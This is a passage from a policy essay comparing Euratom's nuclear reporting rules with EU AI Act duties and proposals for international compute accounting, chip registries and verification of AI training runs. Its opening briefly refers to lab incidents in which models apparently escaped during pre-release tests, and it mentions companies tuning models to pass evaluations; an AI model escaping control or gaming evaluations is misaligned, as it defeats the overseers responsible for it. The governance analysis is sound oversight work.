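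OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's requests for information. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers. Neither company had yet been fined.

The legal basis for a case is uncertain because both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents them as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape before release. The article on Huxiu argues that it may not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and its definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market. On this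 reading, a company would have no duties under the Act for a model it never intended to release, however dangerous the model was.

There is a good argument that some duties begin before release. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and Article 52 provides for notice before training has finished. Neither provision would make much sense if every duty began at release. The argument is strongest for a model that the company means to sell and weakest for one built only for research, so whether a duty applies before release may depend on what the company planned to do with the model. Euratom avoids this problem because an operator must account for its uranium whether or not it sells anything.

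### How the Commission may examine a model

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets the procedural rules. The Commission can require access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it, up to the level that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which the company could otherwise use to adjust its model to pass the tests.

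The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. If it plans to impose a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The answer can be no longer than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the misconduct to impose a fine. New investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, and time spent in court does not count.

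The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, supported the broad access powers but wanted other changes. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, set out the institute's criticisms of the draft, and the Commission accepted only some of what it asked for:

| Criticism of the draft | Final rules |
|---|---|
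| Experts did not have to declare conflicts of interest | They must make a declaration |
| The Commission could order urgent measures only before it opened a case | Unchanged |
| The rules mentioned recurring penalties without saying when the Commission could impose them | Unchanged |
| The Commission did not have to publish a summary of its findings | Unchanged |
| The rules set no minimum length for an evaluation | Unchanged |

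The limit on urgent measures is hard to justify, because evidence of danger may well emerge during an investigation. The Commission could still use Article 93 to ask the developer to restrict its model, so the limit may matter less than it appears. The missing summaries seem a bigger problem, because if the Commission evaluates a model and finds nothing wrong, the public may never learn what it tested.

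### The nuclear and AI duties side by side

Euratom's operators report at every stage from a plant's design to its yearly stocktaking. AI developers owe the same Commission much less:

| | Nuclear operator under Euratom | AI developer under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Setting up an installation or holding nuclear material | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, for a model that will reach the EU market |
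| Frequency | Every month, with a full balance every year | One notice per model, then reports of serious incidents |
| Advance notice | Full design details 200 days before the first uranium arrives | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold |
| Records | Kept while the material is there, and normally for five more years | Up-to-date technical documentation, with a copy kept for ten years after release by a non-EU firm's representative |
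| Routine inspection | Regular visits, seals and cameras | None |
| Sanctions | Warning, loss of benefits, outside administration, loss of material | Fines, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| The state's copy | The firm tells its own government what it reported | None of the notice; incident reports where appropriate |
| Onward transmission | Monthly accounts to the IAEA | None required |

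The two-week deadline is the weakest form of advance notice in this comparison. A company could approve a training run on Monday, start it on Tuesday and notify the Commission two weeks later. By then, the invented company's 10,000 chips would have done nearly half the computing needed to reach the threshold. The Commission learns that a large model is coming, but the company does not have to wait for a reply, so the Commission has no guaranteed time to examine the plan.

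The AI notice reports a single event. The Commission does not receive a monthly statement of how many chips a company has, what they ran or how much compute remains unexplained. The Code's six-monthly updates are somewhat closer to periodic reporting, but they describe a model's risks and do not reconcile the compute used with the hardware a company has. The technical documentation is also a continuing record, but the company provides it only on request.

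The Commission therefore has only the developer's account of a training run. Under Euratom safeguards, a fuel factory reports a shipment and its customer reports the receipt, so both firms would have to lie to make a false entry match. The AI Act does not require the owner of a rented data centre to report the training run as well. If it did, the Commission could check the developer's report against the owner's, at least when the two are separate companies.

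Even an honest estimate can fall on either side of the threshold. If the invented company planned 35 days of training instead of 90, it would have to notify if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their capacity, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but not if they ran at 30 per cent, for a total of 0.9 × 10^25. A fuel factory must state its measurement errors before it handles any uranium. The Act has no equivalent requirement, although Article 53 lets the Commission adopt detailed rules on how developers measure and calculate what they document.

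The AI Act also differs from Euratom safeguards in having no routine inspections. The Commission can get full access to a model's weights and computers, which is at least as intrusive as a visit to a fuel factory, but it has to decide to use that power in a particular case. An evaluation is also aimed at what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it. Someone with the weights could count the model's parameters, but would need the company's records to find out how much data it had processed.

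The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk reports that they argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Verification would need more staff. Soares found that in July 2026 the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission had proposed hiring another 38. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

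The AI Act gives the Commission a better range of penalties than Euratom does. Under the Act, the Commission can set a fine to fit the offence, whereas at Lingen it had to choose between a mild warning and putting the company under administration for four months. A court appeal automatically suspends a Euratom sanction but not a decision under the Act. However, Euratom lets the Commission take away a company's uranium, while the Act lets it keep a model off the European market but not stop a company from training or using the model in California.

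The Commission's main leverage over foreign developers is access to the EU market, but their home governments can push back. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. The German government, by contrast, agreed to the administrators at Lingen within two weeks because, as a Euratom member, it had accepted the rules.

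No global agency receives the AI notices. The Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but nothing requires it to. In the 1960s Soviet diplomats complained that Euratom let allies inspect one another. Critics of the AI Office are more likely to complain that Europe is burdening foreign competitors, because the office supervises many companies from outside Europe. There is no equivalent of the IAEA to test the Commission's findings and show that such critics are wrong.

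## Proposals for AI firms to report to a worldwide body, tested against Euratom

Most proposals for a worldwide AI body would have companies report to their own governments, as nuclear firms do in most of the world. A few would have companies declare their hardware or training runs directly to the international body. Both kinds usually take the IAEA as their model. Few if any mention Euratom, although it is the best working example of direct reporting.

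### Who would declare what to whom

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec asked how complex each equivalent would be, whether it needed international cooperation, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start.

One of these tools is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of the nuclear material at a site. The AI equivalent is a Hardware Inventory Report, in which a developer or data centre operator lists the chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment in use at a data centre. The company would file it confidentially with a central authority. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its present feasibility as low, because no international body can require companies to file.

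The Hardware Inventory Report is a form of direct reporting because companies must submit it themselves, whereas states submit the equivalent nuclear listings to the IAEA. The proposal lacks the legal authority over firms that Euratom's founders established by treaty in 1957.

Krawec gives better ratings to tools that don't rely on compulsion. Krawec rates voluntary reporting as medium, because AI companies already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks and could add summaries of the compute they used. A public database of news reports, patents and chip shipping records gets a high rating, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The IAEA's database of this kind takes in new material twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day sorting it. These tools could start soon, but they would miss anything a company kept secret.

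*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than firms. A national regulator would apply the rules to each country's developers, and the organization would check that the country met common minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

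Their main reason was that a government with a leading AI laboratory would worry about international inspectors taking its technology abroad. A national regulator could also respond faster to a violation. The organisation might still monitor firms directly as a service to countries that could not afford their own regulator, so direct monitoring would be most common in countries with little AI development.

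Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that AI developers report through their own governments but that an international body monitor them directly. Developers would notify their government before a large training run and report large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs. An International AI Agency would set common standards and monitor firms and computing clusters, remotely at first and perhaps later with its own inspectors. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips.

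Other designs are mainly national. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers enter each advanced model in a government register before releasing it, and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would include the compute used and general information about the hardware. National registers would follow international standards so that governments could compare them. But a company could train a model and use it internally for months before it had to register anything. The campaign group ControlAI instead proposes licensing data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and requiring them to track their hardware and check their customers' identities.

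*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty drafts and recommends a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. Each developer would presumably deal mostly with the institute in its own country.

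Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. In their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and verify the limits by tracking chips. Because the agreement is between governments, each would probably have to collect the information from its own companies.

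| Proposal | Who declares | To whom | Role of the international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krawec | Developers or data centre operators | A central international authority | Receives and verifies hardware inventories |
| Trager and colleagues | Developers | National regulators | Certifies countries |
| Belfield | Developers and data centre operators | Their governments | Sets standards and monitors firms and sites |
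| McKernon and colleagues | Developers | National registers | None, apart from shared standards |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Developers, through audits | Probably their national safety institutes | Network of institutes can pause development |
| Scher and colleagues | Probably governments | The coalition | Limits training and tracks chips |

Treaty drafters can also leave the reporting route undecided. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that thresholds and similar details might not belong in the final treaty. It notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. Euratom's members used that flexibility to negotiate as a group and keep their own reporting system. An AI treaty that left the same details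 open would postpone the argument over who reports, and might allow several reporting arrangements to coexist.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) counts 49 proposals for new AI institutions and finds that the IAEA is the most prominent model for enforcing restrictions. A few of the 49 would give an international body power over companies. In one of these, Chowdhury proposes a global body, with funding from the companies that develop or use AI models, that could make binding decisions about those models, including halting their use. Its powers would be closer to Euratom's than those of an "IAEA for AI", but Chowdhury apparently did not use Euratom as a precedent.

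Later work has kept to the same few precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate as the strongest precedents for binding rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists civil aviation, climate science, particle physics and finance among the other fields that scholars have drawn on. Nuclear lawyers, by contrast, still write about Euratom's partnership with the IAEA, as Anne-Friederike Mildenstein does in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The neglect of Euratom matters because the IAEA has little experience of making companies report to it, and so cannot serve as a model for how a body above the state does this.

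### A balance sheet for chips

A fuel factory can balance its accounts by weighing its material, but an AI developer cannot, because a finished computation leaves nothing to weigh. However, a chip can run for at most 24 hours a day, and time used for one job is not available for another. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had could therefore ask it to account for all of their time.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and reports every 90 days:

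| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours) | 216 |
| Declared training | −120 |
| Serving users | −60 |
| Research | −20 |
| Idle | −12 |
| Unexplained | 4 |

The unexplained time is 1.9 per cent of the total, which sounds small. If each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, an assumption that matches the invented Californian company's 40 per cent of 10^15, the missing time is worth:

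4,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 = 5.8×10^24 FLOP

That gap is more than half of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and another quarter with the same gap would take the total past it. There may be an innocent explanation, such as crashed jobs, repairs or logs that record different end times for the same job. The fuel factory's missing 60 kilograms may also have had an innocent explanation, but they were a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb.

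A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2 per cent of this company's capacity. Suppose inspectors wanted a 95 per cent chance of detecting it and accepted a false alarm in 5 per cent of quarters, as in the fuel factory example. The accounting error could then have a standard deviation of at most about 2.1 million chip-hours, or 1 per cent of the total. For a company with a million chips, the limit would be 0.1 per cent. The IAEA expects about 0.3 per cent from a uranium fuel factory, so the largest AI companies would need more accurate accounts than a fuel factory for inspectors to detect a single run at the threshold.

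Computers can record time far more precisely than a factory can weigh powder, so that accuracy may be achievable. False labels are a harder problem. If the company had used the missing 4 million chip-hours for a secret training run, it could have declared 64 million for serving users instead of 60 million, and the totals would have matched. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as customers' bills, to discover that users had not received that much service.

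They could test the idle time more directly. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job. Suppose the company had hidden the 4 million chip-hours by declaring 16 million as idle instead of 12 million. At any moment, about a quarter of the chips declared idle would be working, and ten random challenges to those chips would have a 94 per cent chance of reaching at least one that was working. The auditor would learn that a chip was busy but not what it was computing, which should make the test easier for companies to accept.

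All of this depends on a complete list of chips, because auditors cannot check chips that nobody has declared. The concentrated supply chain makes that list easier to compile. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Belfield found that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors could start with a few sellers' records instead of searching the world for data centres.

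Trager and colleagues suggested exploring a register of chip owners, with an identity number for each chip. If sellers and buyers both reported to the register, its operator could match their entries as the Commission matches shipments of uranium with receipts. If a seller recorded 100,000 chips and the buyer listed 98,000, somebody would have to explain the other 2,000. Those chips could do 6.2×10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Maas and Villalobos cite a non-nuclear precedent, the database of national import and export reports kept under the treaty on trade in endangered species.

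Chips, sites and deliveries are therefore the parts of AI development most like nuclear material. But Euratom has tried direct reporting only for nuclear material, not for the machines that process it.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

An inventory can reveal the theft of a drum of uranium but not the copying of a model's weights, because the developer still has the originals. A stolen model can also run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Hardware accounts could help an international body find a large training run, but they would show little about who held the model once it existed.

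Rented computing poses a different problem, because the company that trains a model may not own any chips. Uranium accounts also distinguish owners from holders, and Euratom requires the operator holding the material to report. For AI, the data centre's operator would know how many chips it had rented out and for how long, while the developer would know what the chips had computed. An international body would need reports from both. Krawec's inventory would cover the data centre's hardware but would not identify the customer or the job.

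A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. If ControlAI's licensing limit of 10^17 operations a second refers to peak speed, a data centre just below it would have about 100 of the example's chips. At 40 per cent of peak, each site could do 3.1×10^23 FLOP in 90 days, so a developer would need 33 unlicensed sites to reach 10^25 in that time, with connections good enough to train one model across all of them. That would be expensive and slow with ordinary methods, but better distributed training would make it easier. Belfield concedes that such advances would greatly weaken the whole case for governing AI through compute.

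More efficient training methods would weaken it too. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but a better algorithm can reduce the compute needed to train a given model. If the compute needed fell by half, the 5.8×10^24 FLOP missing from the invented company's accounts would be enough for a model that had previously taken 1.15×10^25. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. One draft treaty would require a review of its threshold at least once a year, and other researchers recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Euratom's regulation, by contrast, is due for review within ten years.

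Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the total. Scholefield and colleagues note that some would count only a model's initial training, while others would add later improvements and the compute it uses to answer questions. In the chip-hour balance, this choice determines how much of the 80 million hours spent on research and serving users counts towards the threshold. Two companies that did the same work could report different totals unless the international body set the definitions first.

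Even perfect compute accounts would measure only one input to AI capabilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the capabilities themselves have no equivalent to what IAEA inspectors can measure, and that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the agency's form without the knowledge that makes it work. This criticism is strongest against a body that promises to certify models as safe, and weaker against one that only checks whether a company has declared its chips and large training runs, because those are physical facts and the claim is much narrower.

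Researchers are working on how to turn broad promises about AI into claims of this kind. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure. The paper, written by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, describes the three as complementary and says the methods vary in maturity. An international body would probably have to combine them, much as Euratom combines accounts with seals and inspections, but a complete set of methods is not yet ready for use.

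### The case for direct reporting

A government that reports on its companies' behalf can also protect them. Brazil negotiated for months over how much of its enrichment plant IAEA inspectors could see, and a country with a leading AI industry might do the same for a developer it considered vital to its security. Direct reporting prevents the government from altering or withholding a developer's honest report.

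Direct reporting would make state-backed cheating riskier, though it could not prevent it. A government could still order a company to lie, and an American or Chinese developer would find it very hard to defy its own government for the sake of a distant agency. But some employees would know that their company had sent a false report and could expose it, whereas they may never know if officials alter a report after it leaves the company. The United Nations lists protection for whistleblowers among the ways to check developers' claims.

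Uniform data is a more practical benefit. A developer may have its headquarters in one country, rent chips in three others and buy them from a fifth. If every company reported to one body in one format, that body could match sales, rentals and training runs across borders. Companies might welcome this because, as Belfield observes, they do not want to supply slightly different information in a dozen ways.

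Governments could get much of this benefit by agreeing on a common format, as McKernon and colleagues intend for their national registers. The mismatched records at Britain's Capenhurst enrichment site suggest that even closely related national and international rules can produce different figures. A common format probably matters more than the reporting route, but direct reporting makes one easier to keep.

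Direct reporting also makes it clear who is responsible for a mistake. When the factory at Lingen lost track of its uranium, the Commission dealt with the company and did not accuse Germany of anything. Under state-based reporting, the government is responsible for a false entry in its national declaration, and a worldwide body that questions the entry may start a diplomatic dispute. A body that could correct companies directly might raise small errors more often, before they grew into large ones.

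That advantage exists only if the body can penalize companies. A company is not liable in practice if a false report brings no fine, inspection or loss of business. Krawec's low rating for the hardware inventory reflects this problem, which a better reporting form would not solve.

### The case against it

Euratom's rules bind companies automatically under a legal system its members share. The world has no comparable system for AI. GPPi describes global AI governance as fragmented and politically charged, with no binding international agreement in place when the Council of Europe began negotiating one in 2022. The Council's 2024 convention is open to countries outside Europe, but a convention between states does not by itself give an international agency authority over companies.

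Access to markets can replace some of that authority. The EU AI Act already applies to Californian developers that offer their models in Europe. Trager and colleagues would use import bans in a similar way, and Belfield would use the supply of chips. These measures could persuade most commercial developers to report. They would have less effect on a company that trained models only for its own government, or in a country that could make its own advanced chips.

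There is also no worldwide court to hear a developer's appeal or authorise an inspection. Maas and Villalobos describe two proposals that could help fill this gap. Gutierrez proposes an arbitration board where developers could contest an alert issued against them, and another author suggests that AI governance copy the law of the sea, which has its own international court. An arbitration board could protect companies from unfair treatment, but it could not force entry to a locked data centre. The Commission cannot do that either without national police. Participating governments would have to promise to enforce the board's decisions, so enforcement against a company that refused would still depend on the state.

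The greatest practical obstacle is that the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, could keep their companies out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by leaving inspections voluntary for the nuclear-weapon states. An AI body could not do the same, because exempting the leading AI powers would exempt most of the training runs it was meant to monitor.

Neither the United States nor China appears to have formally rejected a worldwide reporting body, but both have so far preferred to deal with each other. Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Washington had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* was published. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports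 that in November the two countries were developing a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents involving their models, which is the simplest form of state-based reporting. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a similarly modest arrangement in which the two countries would share selected information about emerging threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities.

This refusal might not last. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments could limit advanced AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, Washington and Beijing each have a reason to want reliable accounts from the other's companies. That does not mean either would let its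 own companies report directly to an international body.

AI companies have asked for some limits. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers requested American government support for tools to pace the development of automated AI research, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI was calling for limits on how powerful AI could become, and Anthropic wanted development to keep pace with safety measures. These statements weaken the claim that developers would resist any outside check, but they fall far short of an agreement to send monthly accounts abroad.

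Critics could also say that a body with power over only a few companies might fall under their influence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists industry capture and the slow pace of diplomacy among the risks for an international AI institution. Euratom can compare hundreds of operators with one another, whereas an AI body might depend on five to ten companies for information and on their former staff for expertise. National regulators face the same danger, and a small country's regulator probably has fewer ways to resist it. The risk of capture is therefore a better argument for publishing findings and employing independent experts than for sending reports through the state.

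Finally, outsiders may not trust a regional body to inspect its own members' companies. A Chinese official could object to a European or American AI inspectorate as Soviet diplomats once objected to Euratom. The response then was to have the IAEA make independent measurements, which could also address some of the other objections.

### A regional collector and a global verifier

A reporting system for AI could copy the division of work in the 1973 agreement between Euratom and the IAEA. Companies would report directly to a regional body that already had legal power over them, and a worldwide body would receive the accounts and check them.

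In Europe, the AI Office could be the regional body. Suppose a French developer rents 20,000 chips from a data centre in Sweden for a 30-day month, or 14.4 million chip-hours. The data centre reports that it supplied 14 million, and the developer reports using 12 million. The office asks both companies about the 2 million difference, corrects the accounts if there is a good explanation, and sends them to the worldwide body. That body chooses which data centres to visit, counts the chips there and sends them its own challenges. To hide a run, the developer would need the data centre to lie as well, and both companies' records would have to match what the worldwide body found on a visit they had not planned for.

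To keep sensitive information in Europe, the verifier could read technical records at the AI Office, as IAEA staff can read sensitive plant designs on Community premises. This would partly address the fear of leaked technology that led Trager and colleagues to propose keeping international inspectors away from firms.

The EU would need new legislation to do this, because the AI Act requires only one notice for each large model. The AI Office would also need enough technical staff and equipment to check companies' figures itself, as Euratom does. Otherwise, the worldwide body would gain little from working with it.

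Countries outside a regional body could join individually, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. Companies in Europe would then report directly to a supranational body, while those elsewhere, including in the United States and China, would report to their national regulators. The worldwide body could compensate by inspecting more where a government had close ties to its AI developers, as the IAEA can with state-owned nuclear plants.

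The United States and China might prefer a joint inspectorate modelled on ABACC, whose Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check each other's nuclear plants but have no power over companies. Each government could inspect the other's data centres, and they would not need a common court. But Argentina and Brazil were already reconciling when they created ABACC, whereas Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving apart.

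A worldwide AI body could inspect major sites more thoroughly than the IAEA, whose inspectors have to sample because Europe alone has hundreds of nuclear installations. If only five to ten companies continue to conduct the largest training runs, as Belfield expects, inspectors could visit every major site several times a year without relying on a regional body's reports. Smaller sites would still require sampling, and a developer that wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to use them.
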